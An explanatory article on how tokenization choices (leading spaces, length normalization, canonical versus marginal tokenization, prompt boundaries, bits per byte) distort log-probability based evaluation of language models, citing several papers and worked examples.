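# Tokenization artifacts in log-probability based evaluation of language models

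## How token probabilities become a test score

A language model is a program that takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A chatbot produces its replies by drawing one piece after another from those probabilities. One way to test a model is to have it write answers and then grade them. Another is log-probability based evaluation, in which the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each answer in a fixed set and counts the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability. This method needs no grader and no sampling, and it works on models that cannot hold a conversation.

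A language model assigns probabilities to individual tokens, the units of text it reads and predicts, so the tester has to build an answer's score from the probabilities of its tokens. A tokenization artifact is a difference in test scores caused by how the tokenizer splits the text or how the tester handles the resulting tokens, rather than by what the model has learned about the subject of the test.

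### Tokens, and the space before a word

A token is often a whole word or part of one. The tokenizer, a fixed procedure separate from the model, splits text into tokens from a set vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a data compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words, because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled words outside them poorly.

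Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a preset number of times. The ordered list of joins is the tokenizer. In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, the training text contains only "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The procedure learns to join "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", and also "e" and "r" at the end of a word. The same joins turn the new word "lower" into two tokens, "low" and "er". *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that each string has exactly one result, called its canonical tokenization, because the joins always apply in the same order. Other token sequences can spell the same string, such as the five single letters of "lower", but the tokenizer never outputs them.

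Tokenizers need a rule for spaces. Sennrich and colleagues put a special symbol at the end of each word. Most later tokenizers instead use pattern matching to split the text into chunks before any joining starts, and they group the space between two words with the second word. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes this splitting step, and *Pruned BPE* (2026) calls this treatment of spaces the common convention of GPT-style tokenizers.

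A word in the middle of a sentence usually has the preceding space inside its token, while the same word at the start of a line does not. This is also true of single letters. In a multiple-choice question, each option is on its own line, as in "D. Oxide", and the letter is the token "D". If the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the answer follows after a space, the letter is the token " D". In Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423, according to *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of this detail. The model receives only these numbers, which don't show that the two tokens contain the same letter, so it has to learn any connection between them from data.

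### From tokens to the probability of an answer

At each position, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

For an answer of one token, that is the end of the matter. For a longer answer the tester applies the chain rule of probability. The probability of the whole string is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward on a computer, so testers add logarithms instead. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

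$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This sum is the answer's log-probability. It is never above zero, and closer to zero means more probable. Suppose a model gives " breathing" a probability of 0.005 after some prompt, and then gives " mask" a probability of 0.5 after " breathing". The natural logarithms are about −5.3 and −0.7, so the answer " breathing mask" scores about −6.0. Each additional token adds a number that is zero or negative, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones.

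Scoring an answer takes little computation because the model does not have to generate any text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing library, does it. The program appends the answer to the prompt and runs the model once over the combined text. This run gives the model's predictions at every position, so the program can look up the log-probability of each token in the answer and add them up. A question with four long answers takes at most four runs. If the answers are single tokens, one run covers all of them.

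The harness tokenizes the prompt and the answer separately and then joins the two lists of tokens. As Biderman and colleagues note, most tokenizers do not guarantee that this gives the same tokens as tokenizing the combined text. The mismatch usually comes from a space at the end of the prompt, which the tokenizer would normally have attached to the answer. The harness therefore moves such a space from the prompt to the answer, which removes the mismatch in most cases but not all.

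### One question, three readouts

A readout is a method of getting an answer from a model. Three are in common use, and all three work on the following question from ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. It asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system, and the options are safety goggles, a breathing mask (the correct answer), rubber gloves and a lead apron. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) use this question in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* to explain the two readouts that rely on probabilities.

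In option-letter scoring the prompt contains the question and the labelled options:

```
Question: [the question]
A. safety goggles
B. breathing mask
C. rubber gloves
D. lead apron
Answer:
```

The tester then compares the probabilities of four strings, " A", " B", " C" and " D", each with its leading space. Each label here is a single token, so this is also a case of first-token scoring, in which the tester takes the answer from the probabilities of the first token after the prompt. Suppose the model gives " B" a probability of 0.45, " D" 0.15, " A" 0.10 and " C" 0.05 (all figures in this worked example are invented). The tester takes B as the model's answer because it has the highest probability. The four probabilities add up to only 0.75 because the rest went to tokens that are not labels, such as a line break. A tester who also wants a measure of confidence usually rescales the four to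 sum to one, as *Mind the Gap* does, which raises B's probability from 0.45 to 0.60.

In answer-text scoring, the prompt is only the question followed by "Answer:", and the tester scores each full answer as a continuation. Researchers also call this the cloze formulation, after the fill-in-the-blank exercise. Because the prompt doesn't list the options, the correct answer competes for probability with every other sensible way of answering, including "a respirator".

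To get a written answer, the tester gives the model the question, usually with the options, and lets it generate text, such as "The correct answer is B, a breathing mask." A program then grades the text without using probabilities. It searches for a letter, typically with a pattern such as "answer is" followed by a capital.

| Readout | Options in the prompt? | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
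| Option-letter scoring | Yes | " A", " B", " C", " D" |
| Answer-text scoring | No | " safety goggles", " breathing mask", " rubber gloves", " lead apron" |
| Written answer | Usually | A letter or phrase that a program finds in the generated text |

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) include a hybrid that lists the options without letters and then scores the full answer texts. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the question and answer together as one text and picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity, which averages over tokens. Two papers can therefore compute "cloze" accuracy differently on the same benchmark.

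The written answer is the closest of the three to how people use a chatbot, but it is an unreliable standard for judging the other two. Biderman and colleagues call pattern-based extraction highly imperfect, because models phrase their answers differently and a pattern that suits one model will miss another's answers. A program looking for a letter would give no credit for "You would want a respirator for that," even though the answer is right. Some testers use a second language model to extract the answer instead, which costs more and, according to *Mind the Gap*, can give different results depending on the model they choose.

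### Three choices that can change the winner

The tester must first choose which token to read. In the option-letter prompt above, the text stops at "Answer:" and the tester reads " B", the token that includes the space. Another tester might reasonably end the prompt with a space and read the plain token "B", because that is the token in the list of options. The model's input then ends in a lone space token, which it would rarely have seen before a word in training, so its probabilities may well shift. If "A" came out at 0.30 and "B" at 0.25, the same model's answer would change from the breathing mask to the goggles, even though the prompt looks the same on the page. Testers differ on which token they read, and *Mind the Gap* found that this choice alone changes which of its 15 models leads on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.

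The choice between two answers can also depend on the tokenizer and on how the tester handles length. In the earlier example, " breathing mask" had a log-probability of −6.0. If " lead apron" gets −5.0, it scores higher on the plain sum. Because the plain sum favours short answers, many testers would divide it by length first. They must then choose a unit of length.

| Scoring rule | " breathing mask" | " lead apron" | Winner |
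|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −6.0 | −5.0 | Lead apron |
| Per token, both answers two tokens long | −3.0 | −2.5 | Lead apron |
| Per token, " breathing" split into two tokens | −2.0 | −2.5 | Breathing mask |
| Per byte (15 bytes against 11) | −0.40 | −0.45 | Breathing mask |

The second and third rows differ only in the tokenizer. Two models could assign the same probability to every string, while one has " breathing" in its vocabulary and the other builds it from " breath" and "ing". Their per-token scores would differ, and only one would get the question right. The research group EleutherAI, which develops the evaluation harness, gives this as its reason for not reporting per-token scores. The first and last rows use the same model and tokenizer and differ only in the length rule.

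Dividing by bytes removes the token count from the formula, but the result still depends on the tokenizer because the model learned its probabilities on tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo show this with the extreme case of an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Under the plain sum, the answer with the fewest tokens scores highest. A different tokenizer can therefore change which of the four answers scores highest, even though the model has learned nothing.

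The tokenizer's effect on a score is arguably not an artifact, because the evaluation harness treats a model and its tokenizer as a single system, and anyone who chooses the model gets both. That argument is fair up to a point, but it is weaker for the other two choices, because the tester makes them and the model's user never encounters them.

### Who still scores probabilities, and why

Testers who want to know how well a finished chatbot answers questions can usually get its written answers, and these are usually a better guide than token probabilities. Researchers still use probability scoring in 2026 because much research on language models has other aims.

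The largest group of people who use log-probability scoring work with base models, which are trained only to predict text. Instruction-tuned models are trained further, on examples of requests and good replies or on ratings of replies, so that they answer the questions they are given. A base model given an exam question may instead continue with a second exam question, since that is what often comes next in documents containing exam questions. Its written output is therefore weak evidence of whether it could tell the right answer from a wrong one. Its probabilities can still show this, and Biderman and colleagues recommend using them for base models and for small or weak models generally.

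Evaluators must also choose whether to score the probabilities of the answer text or of the option letters. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding* scores its base models on answer text because base models typically need a few solved examples in the prompt before they produce a letter at all. Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model with 20 billion parameters, reached 72.4% on ARC-Easy with answer-text scoring but 26.5% with option letters, where blind guessing among four options gives about 25%. After examining the model's output, they concluded that it was failing at the format of the task. They remark that if option letters had been the standard at the time, researchers might have written off the training data as garbage. Larger and newer models perform far better with letters. Both formats remain in use, and *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares them across 22 models.

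Developers also need test scores while they are still training a model. They often choose training data by training several small models, one on each candidate dataset, and keeping the dataset whose model scores best. They also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Qian and colleagues study this situation with 26 models of 2 billion parameters in four languages and 80 tasks. Accuracy can miss gradual improvement because it scores each question as one or zero. If a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.05 to 0.20 over weeks of training, its score on that question stays at zero until that answer becomes more probable than the others. The probability itself shows the improvement. Scoring these models on the text they write would mostly produce noise, and a misleading score can lead developers to train the full-sized model on the wrong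 data.

Researchers who study models' opinions use label probabilities for a different reason. Opinion polls report percentages, and the probabilities of the labels A to D give figures that look like percentages from a single run, whereas written answers would require asking the same question many times. A well-known example is the 2023 work of Santurkar and colleagues, which compared models' answers with those of the American public. *Mind the Gap* lists it among the studies that use the letter token without a leading space.

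In circuit analysis, researchers try to find which internal parts of a network produce a given behaviour by switching off or altering one component at a time and measuring the effect on the output. They often measure the difference between the logits of a correct token and an incorrect one. This difference shifts slightly even when a component has only a small effect, whereas the written answer changes only when the effect is large enough. However, the finding then concerns only one pair of tokens at one position.

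All of these groups need access to the probabilities, but they mostly lack it for the strongest commercial models. Biderman and colleagues noted in 2024 that many providers withhold log-probabilities or severely restrict them, and the large companies' documentation still shows this two years later. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's main interfaces, log-probabilities are available only for tokens that the model outputs, with at most 20 alternatives at each position, and support for the interface's settings varies by model. Option-letter scoring is therefore possible if the model supports the log-probability setting and all four labels are among the 20. Answer-text scoring is apparently not possible, because users cannot submit " breathing mask" and request its log-probability.

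Reasoning models, which generate hidden working before they reply, are even harder to test this way. According to OpenAI's guide to these models, users cannot read the hidden tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn the reasoning off. Even if a tester could get the probabilities for the first visible token, they would describe the model's state after it had worked through the problem, when the answer was probably already fixed. A poster in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, though this is thin evidence and concerns the GPT-5 series. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the company's interface for running software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty.

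Research on probability scoring has therefore concentrated on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Mind the Gap* tested only such models for this reason, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Companies with closed models can compute any probability for those models themselves, but outsiders cannot rescore the results.

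## The probability of a string that can be tokenized in many ways

The chain rule gives the probability of one sequence of tokens, but a tester wants the probability of a piece of text. The two can differ because several token sequences may spell the same text. As an invented example, suppose a vocabulary contains the tokens " mask", " m" and "ask". After some prompt, a model gives " mask" a probability of 0.20. It gives " m" a probability of 0.30 and then "ask" a probability of 0.10, so the two-token spelling has a probability of 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. If the model were generating text, the text " mask" would appear next with a probability of 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. The tokenizer produces only the single-token spelling, so the tester records 0.20, which is 87% of the total.

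In general, the probability of a string $s$ is the sum over every token sequence $t$ that spells it:

$$P(s) = \sum_{t \,:\, \mathrm{decode}(t) = s} P(t)$$

The sum of the probabilities of all of a string's tokenizations is called its marginal probability. Evaluations count only the probability of the canonical tokenization. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes the rest as probability lost to token sequences that never occur. The model gives each of these sequences a little probability, even though the training data contains none of them, because the softmax function never outputs exactly zero.

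Testers drop these terms because there are too many to add up. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy vocabulary of six tokens that can spell "cab" in four ways: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) reports 78 ways to tokenize "Hello, world" with GPT-2's vocabulary. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) describes computing the exact sum as NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

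The missing probability affects a multiple-choice score only if some answers lose a larger share of their probability than others. If every answer lost 13%, the ranking would stay the same. But suppose a rival to " mask" has a probability of 0.21 and only one tokenization. The rival ranks first under canonical scoring but falls behind " mask" when all tokenizations are summed.

### How much probability goes missing

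Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, made an early measurement of the probability of a text summed over its tokenizations. They trained language models on English and German news. Since they could not add up every tokenization of a document, they estimated the sum by importance sampling, which draws tokenizations from a distribution that is easier to sample, divides the model's probability for each by the chance of drawing it, and averages the results. They drew 128 tokenizations of each document using their unigram tokenizer, which assigns its own probabilities to different ways of splitting a text.

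The difference was negligible on news from the training set. It grew on text unlike the training data, reaching 0.9% on German web pages and 1.9% on English scientific abstracts. These percentages refer to perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. The relative change in log-probability is smaller. A 1.9% drop in a perplexity of 179 reduces the average negative log-probability per word, about 5.2 nats, by about 0.02 nats, or roughly 0.4%.

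Cao and Rimell also found that only about five of the 128 tokenizations contributed much to the sum. One likely reason is that the model handled a word poorly when its tokenization changed within a document. On held-out news, the average loss (the negative log-probability) was 4.19 for the first appearance of a word, 2.59 for a repeat with the same tokens, and 16.69 for a repeat with different tokens. The model had largely failed to connect the two tokenizations, so it gave almost no probability to sequences that mix them.

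The unigram method does not work for byte-pair encoding, which has no probabilities to sample from. Chirkova and colleagues therefore used the language model itself to sample 30 tokenizations of each passage, one word at a time. They tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows how much bits per character, a measure of log-probability, fell when they counted all tokenizations instead of one.

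| Text | Model | Fall in bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-2 | 0.30% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% |
| Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.56% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.99% |
| Transcribed speeches | BLOOM | 0.23% |
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% |
| Urdu | BLOOM | 1.00% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% |
| C++ code | BLOOM | 0.98% |

Rare, complex words seem to account for at least part of the gap. For 90% of words in the Wikipedia text, the sampling procedure chose the canonical tokenization with a probability above 0.999. For 0.7% of words, including "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine", that probability was below 0.5. A science benchmark whose answers are technical terms is therefore more exposed to this gap than the averages suggest, especially if only one of the four options is such a term.

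Vieira and colleagues later measured a much larger difference. They compared canonical scoring with a sum over many tokenizations for four newer models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the sum lowered the bits per byte by 16% to 19% (from 0.76 to 0.64 for Llama-3.2-1B). They suggest that the most likely tokenization is often not the canonical one, but *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that in practice the canonical tokenization is the most likely and its probability is very close to the full sum.

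The smaller figures look more reliable. Vieira and colleagues used only the first 4,000 bytes of one Wikipedia-based dataset. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* later compared their summing method with one that counts only canonical tokenizations, using a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters on 10,000 passages. Both methods had a loss of 0.986 ± 0.003 per byte. If other tokenizations held enough probability to lower the loss by 16%, the summing method should have had a much lower loss. Perhaps the short passage or something in the baseline was unusual.

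Researchers still disagree about whether the leftover probability is negligible, and part of the disagreement may be due to text length. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* also found that OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gives roughly 0.13% probability per token to next tokens that would break the canonical form. This hardly matters for an answer of one or two tokens, but over 100 generated tokens the model would have about a 12% chance of leaving the canonical form at least once.

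Researchers also disagree about what to do with the probability of noncanonical token sequences. Cao and Rimell want testers to include it, so that the result depends less on the tokenizer and more on the model. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* treats it as a mistake, setting it to zero and redistributing it among the canonical sequences. This raised the probability of held-out text for several models. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* cites evidence that noncanonical sequences alone can beat ordinary decoding on question-answering tasks, so they evidently carry some information that would be lost by discarding them. Canonical scoring still looks like a good approximation for ranking short answers in ordinary English.

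### When the prompt ends in the middle of a token

Canonical scoring assumes that the tester has the canonical sequence. A badly placed break between prompt and answer can violate this assumption and cause errors far larger than a percent or two. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* calls this the prompt boundary problem and illustrates it with the prompt "Hello wor".

The tokenizer processes the prompt separately from its continuation and splits it into "Hello" and " wor", so the model has to complete the word with a new token, "ld". But the tokenizer always splits "Hello world" into "Hello" and " world", so " wor" was never followed by "ld" in the training data, and the model in effect learned that "ld" doesn't come after " wor". OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 here, even though the prompt already contains part of the word. That is about sixty times lower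 than the 0.03 it gives " world" after "Hello" alone.

A single space at the end of a prompt can also make the right continuation far less probable. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and it assigned a probability of 0.98 to the right next token, " one". When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the right next token became "one" without a leading space, and its probability was only 0.0000005. The model continued with "ills of the world" instead.

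They turn this into a test for any way of querying a model. They take two possible continuations that start with the same characters, such as " one" and " ills", and move the shared characters into the prompt. The relative probability of the two should not change, since the full texts are the same. Ordinary tokenization fails this test because " one" is far more probable than " ills" before the move and less probable afterwards. The failure matters for multiple-choice scoring because the score depends only on the relative probabilities of the candidates.

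To measure how much this hurts prediction in general, *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* cut 100,000 English documents at random points and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. The model was right 29% of the time with ordinary tokenization and 82% of the time with a method that corrects for the boundary. The correction lowered its loss from 6.94 to 0.87 bits per character, which is close to its normal performance.

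These numbers are a worst case, because a random cut usually falls inside a word. A benchmark prompt typically ends at a natural break, with "Answer:", and the evaluation harness moves any final space into the answer. English multiple-choice tests that follow this practice should mostly avoid the problem. It still arises when a tester ends the prompt with a space and scores the answer letter without a leading space. Experiments that change only this detail measure its effect on accuracy.

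Split tokens are harder to avoid in Chinese because it has no spaces between words and one token can cover several words. Even a prompt that ends after a complete word can split a token. On randomly cut Chinese text, the correction raised the next-character accuracy of a small Qwen3 model from 33% to 53%. The problem also arises in code, since programmers often ask for a completion halfway through a name. On Python problems in which the prompt stops at a random point in the solution, the correction raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 57% to 82%.

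A common remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's next token to start with the removed characters. This fixes the proverb example, because the lone space is removed and the model generates " one". But token healing goes back only one token, which isn't always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Healing removes the "l" and requires a token starting with "l", but the most likely one is "l" again. The token " wor", which is the real error, remains. Vieira and colleagues report that GPT-2 completes this prompt as "Hello, worlwide".

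### Where a word ends

The end of an answer can be ambiguous even when there is a clean break before it. The token " mark" includes the space before the word but not the one after it, so the next token may start a new word or continue this one with "er" or "ed". The probability of " mark" therefore includes some of the probability of "marker" and "marked".

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities computed this way can sum to more than one. The probability of " mark" already includes the probability of " mark" followed by "er", so a sum over all words counts "marker" twice. The error also affects the next word. In "I was a mat in", the word "mat" is odd, but the token " mat" is less so because it could be the start of "matron". The low probability falls instead on " in", because "ron" is very likely to follow " mat"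 here.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction. Let $c$ be the tokens of the context, $w$ the tokens of the word, and $B$ the set of tokens that begin a new word, together with the end-of-text token. Then:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{context}) = P(w \mid c) \times \frac{\sum_{b \in B} P(b \mid c, w)}{\sum_{b \in B} P(b \mid c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word ends where it seems to. The denominator is the probability that the previous word had ended, since the context might also stop partway through a word. Suppose, again with invented figures, that " mark" has a probability of 0.020 after "She saw the", and that a new word follows " mark" 60% of the time and follows "the" 99% of the time. The corrected probability is 0.020 × 0.60 / 0.99, or about 0.012. The model already computes every probability in the formula when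 it scores the text, so the correction needs no extra run.

Tokenizers that mark the end of a word, as the original method of Sennrich and colleagues did, usually need no correction. The exceptions include words before punctuation, which some of these tokenizers leave unmarked. For tokenizers that mark the beginning of a word, Pimentel and Meister give a separate formula for the first word of a text, because it often has no leading space.

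They tested whether the correction matters by repeating earlier studies that used a word's negative log-probability to predict how long people spend reading it, with GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes and four sets of English reading times. The corrected values predicted reading times slightly better but did not change the earlier studies' conclusions. The improvement was too small to be statistically significant for most individual models, but across all the models together it was consistent and significant on all four sets.

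Answer-text scoring has the same ambiguity, because the usual score stops at the answer's last token. The score for " breathing mask" includes " breathing masks" if the tokenizer builds the plural by adding "s", and excludes it if " masks" is a single token. When all the answers follow the same prompt, the denominator of the correction is the same for each and cancels out, but the numerator differs, so an answer whose last word often continues into a longer one scores too high. The reading-time results suggest that this effect is usually small, but they are averages over running text and do not test cases where two answers have similar scores.

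### Converting token probabilities to characters or bytes

Boundary errors arise because the tester replaces a string with one token sequence too early. The exact solution is to compute the probability of the string itself. Vieira and colleagues do this with a covering, the set of all token sequences that spell the string, including those whose last token runs past its end. For "Hello, worl" the covering contains the sequence ending in " world", which has 98% of the probability, along with those ending in " worldwide" and " worldview". The probability that a text begins with "Hello, worl" is the sum of the probabilities of the sequences in the covering. The probability that "d" comes next is the same sum for "Hello, world" divided by the sum for "Hello, worl".

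The complete covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 members, and the number can grow exponentially with length. Vieira and colleagues therefore also give an approximation that reads the string one character at a time and keeps only the most probable groups of sequences. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the text. With Llama-3.2-1B on a single GPU, it processed 115 bytes per second when keeping two groups and 5 bytes per second when keeping 128. Keeping more than about eight groups improved accuracy only slightly.

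*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* avoid an exponential amount of computation by leaving out noncanonical sequences. The second paper's method is called ByteSampler. In a canonical sequence, the text well before the end of the prompt can be split in only one way, so the candidates all start with the same long run of tokens and differ only in the last few characters. With byte-pair encoding, ByteSampler can also quickly discard noncanonical sequences by checking each pair of neighbouring tokens.

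Both methods are "exact" in a narrower sense than the full covering. They reproduce the model's probabilities except for whatever the model puts on noncanonical sequences, which is little if the smaller measurements above are right. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* compares the costs on random passages of 100 characters:

| Method | Sequences it counts | Tokens the model must process |
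|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenization | One | 23.5 |
| Full covering | All | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* | Canonical, except that the last pair of tokens may not be | 73.0, or 25.6 when it reuses earlier computation |
| ByteSampler | Canonical | 24.2 |

Correcting only the boundary and then generating ordinary tokens added no measurable time with Llama-3.1-8B, which took 2.84 seconds to generate 512 bytes with the correction and 2.85 seconds without it. Generating the whole text byte by byte took 13.7 seconds, because the model has to run for every byte instead of every token. Compatibility is a more practical limit, since ByteSampler works with the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen and OLMo 2, while the earlier exact method supports a different family that includes Llama 2 and Mistral. Neither supports Google's Gemma 1 to 3 or Moonshot's Kimi K2.

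In a multiple-choice test, the conversion gives the same ranking of answers whether the space is placed in the prompt or in the answer. The probability of an answer becomes the probability of the prompt and answer together, divided by the probability of the prompt. Moving the space from the answer to the prompt leaves the combined text unchanged and changes only the divisor, which is the same for every answer. The conversion does not mark where the last word ends, so the probability of text beginning with " mask" still includes " masks". To exclude such longer words, Pimentel and Meister suggest adding up the probabilities of the word followed by each character that could end it, such as a space or a full stop.

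## Units for comparing models with different tokenizers

Converting a model's output to characters or bytes gives exact probabilities for single strings. To compare whole models, researchers usually use a method that needs less computation. They pick a long text that none of the models trained on, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, and divide by the length of the text. The unit of length can change how the models rank, but only if their tokenizers differ.

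### Loss per token and perplexity

During training, developers track the loss per token, which is the negative log-probability of the text divided by its number of tokens. With natural logarithms, this loss is in nats, and perplexity is *e* raised to it. *The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley et al., 2023) notes that a model that gives equal probability to all *M* tokens in its vocabulary has a perplexity of *M*. Perplexity is therefore roughly the number of equally likely options at each step.

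A larger vocabulary gives the model more tokens to choose from, so each prediction tends to be harder. Each token also covers more text, so the model makes fewer predictions. The average loss per token rises because the predictions are harder, but it doesn't reflect that there are fewer of them. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizer design, therefore describes token-level perplexity as biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

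An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Two models read the same passage of 1,000 bytes:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss (nats) | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.692 |

Model 2 has the lower total loss, so it gives the passage a probability *e*²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times higher than Model 1 does, even though Model 1's loss per token is clearly lower.

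### Bits per byte

The last row of the table comes from dividing the total loss by something that belongs to the text. If the total loss is $L$ nats, and the text has $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{B \ln 2} = \frac{N}{B} \times \frac{L}{N \ln 2}$$

The factor $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits. The right-hand side is tokens per byte times bits per token. The result also measures how well a model can compress text. An ideal compression program using Model 2's predictions would need about 692 bits to store the passage, which takes up 8,000 bits uncompressed.

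*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) uses bits per byte as its preferred metric for an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text, citing "its invariance to different tokenization schemes". The paper chooses bytes over characters because Unicode is ambiguous about what counts as one character. For example, an emoji can be one picture on the screen but several symbols in the file. GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on this collection, so a loss of 2.0 nats per token is about 0.85 bits per byte. On any given text, bits per character is bits per byte times a constant, so the two metrics rank models identically.

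Biderman and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues with popularizing bits per byte. Their evaluation harness reports it together with perplexity per byte and perplexity per word, and they describe all three as tokenization-agnostic. Perplexity per byte is 2 raised to the bits per byte, so it adds no information. Stanić and colleagues use the same quantity under the name normalised perplexity. Researchers still use bits per byte in late 2026, for example in *Byte Language Models* (2026) to compare models "fairly" across tokenizations.

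Some effects of the tokenizer remain after the division, even in ordinary use. Evaluators add up the loss for only the canonical tokenization, which slightly overstates the text's negative log-probability. The harness also cuts long documents into chunks that fill the model's context window, and the first tokens of each chunk are hard to predict because little text comes before them. The window holds a fixed number of tokens, so a tokenizer with longer tokens fits more text into each chunk and splits the document in fewer places. Longer windows reduce this effect.

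Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, are more cautious about bits per byte than most people who use it. Their benchmark, Paloma, measures loss on 546 kinds of English text and code. In their guidelines, they recommend giving all models the same vocabulary, because dividing by bytes only partially addresses differences in vocabulary. They do this for the models they train, and use bits per byte for models that others have released. Stanić and colleagues add that when both the model and the tokenizer differ, it is unclear which caused a difference in the score.

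### Models that have learned nothing

Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight works, *The Pile* among them, that call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer or fair across tokenizers. They argue that this description is wrong, and test it with their untrained model, which gives every token the same probability (as a network with random weights nearly does under the initialization schemes they consider). If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, each token of the text then costs $\log_2 V$ bits, whatever it is:

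$$\text{bits per byte (untrained)} = \frac{N}{B} \times \log_2 V$$

If the unit were independent of the tokenizer, this product would be the same for every tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo built a byte-pair encoding from 10 GB of English web text and counted the tokens in another 1.04 GB at every vocabulary size from 256 to 1,048,576. With 256 tokens, one for each byte, the score is 8 bits per byte. It falls to 3.24 at a vocabulary of 24,114, then rises to 3.93 at the largest size. Between those last two sizes, the number of bits per token rises by 37%, from 14.6 to 20, while the number of tokens falls by only about 12%. A larger vocabulary lowers the score only when it reduces the number of tokens by a larger factor than it increases the bits per token.

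They repeated the count on five other kinds of text:

| Text | Vocabulary with the lowest score | Bits per byte there | Bits per byte at the largest vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Computer code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Chinese | No minimum found | – | 3.21 |

The odd result for Hindi probably comes from the GPT-2 splitting rule used in all these runs, which breaks Hindi words at their vowel signs and so stops tokens from growing. The tokenization algorithm also affects the score. SuperBPE, a variant whose later tokens can span several words, scores lower than ordinary byte-pair encoding at every vocabulary size past the point where the two diverge. At a vocabulary of 200,000, the released versions of the two tokenizers differ by 0.88 bits per byte with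 no training.

This head start comes from the tokenizer's training text. Tokens drawn at random from a 24,000-token English vocabulary form a jumble of English words and word parts, whereas random bytes form noise. The uniform model over the larger vocabulary therefore gives ordinary English a much higher probability. A tokenizer that learns nothing gives no such advantage. If it cuts the text into blocks of *k* bytes, there are 256 to the power *k* possible blocks, so each block takes 8*k* bits and the score is 8 bits per byte for every *k*.

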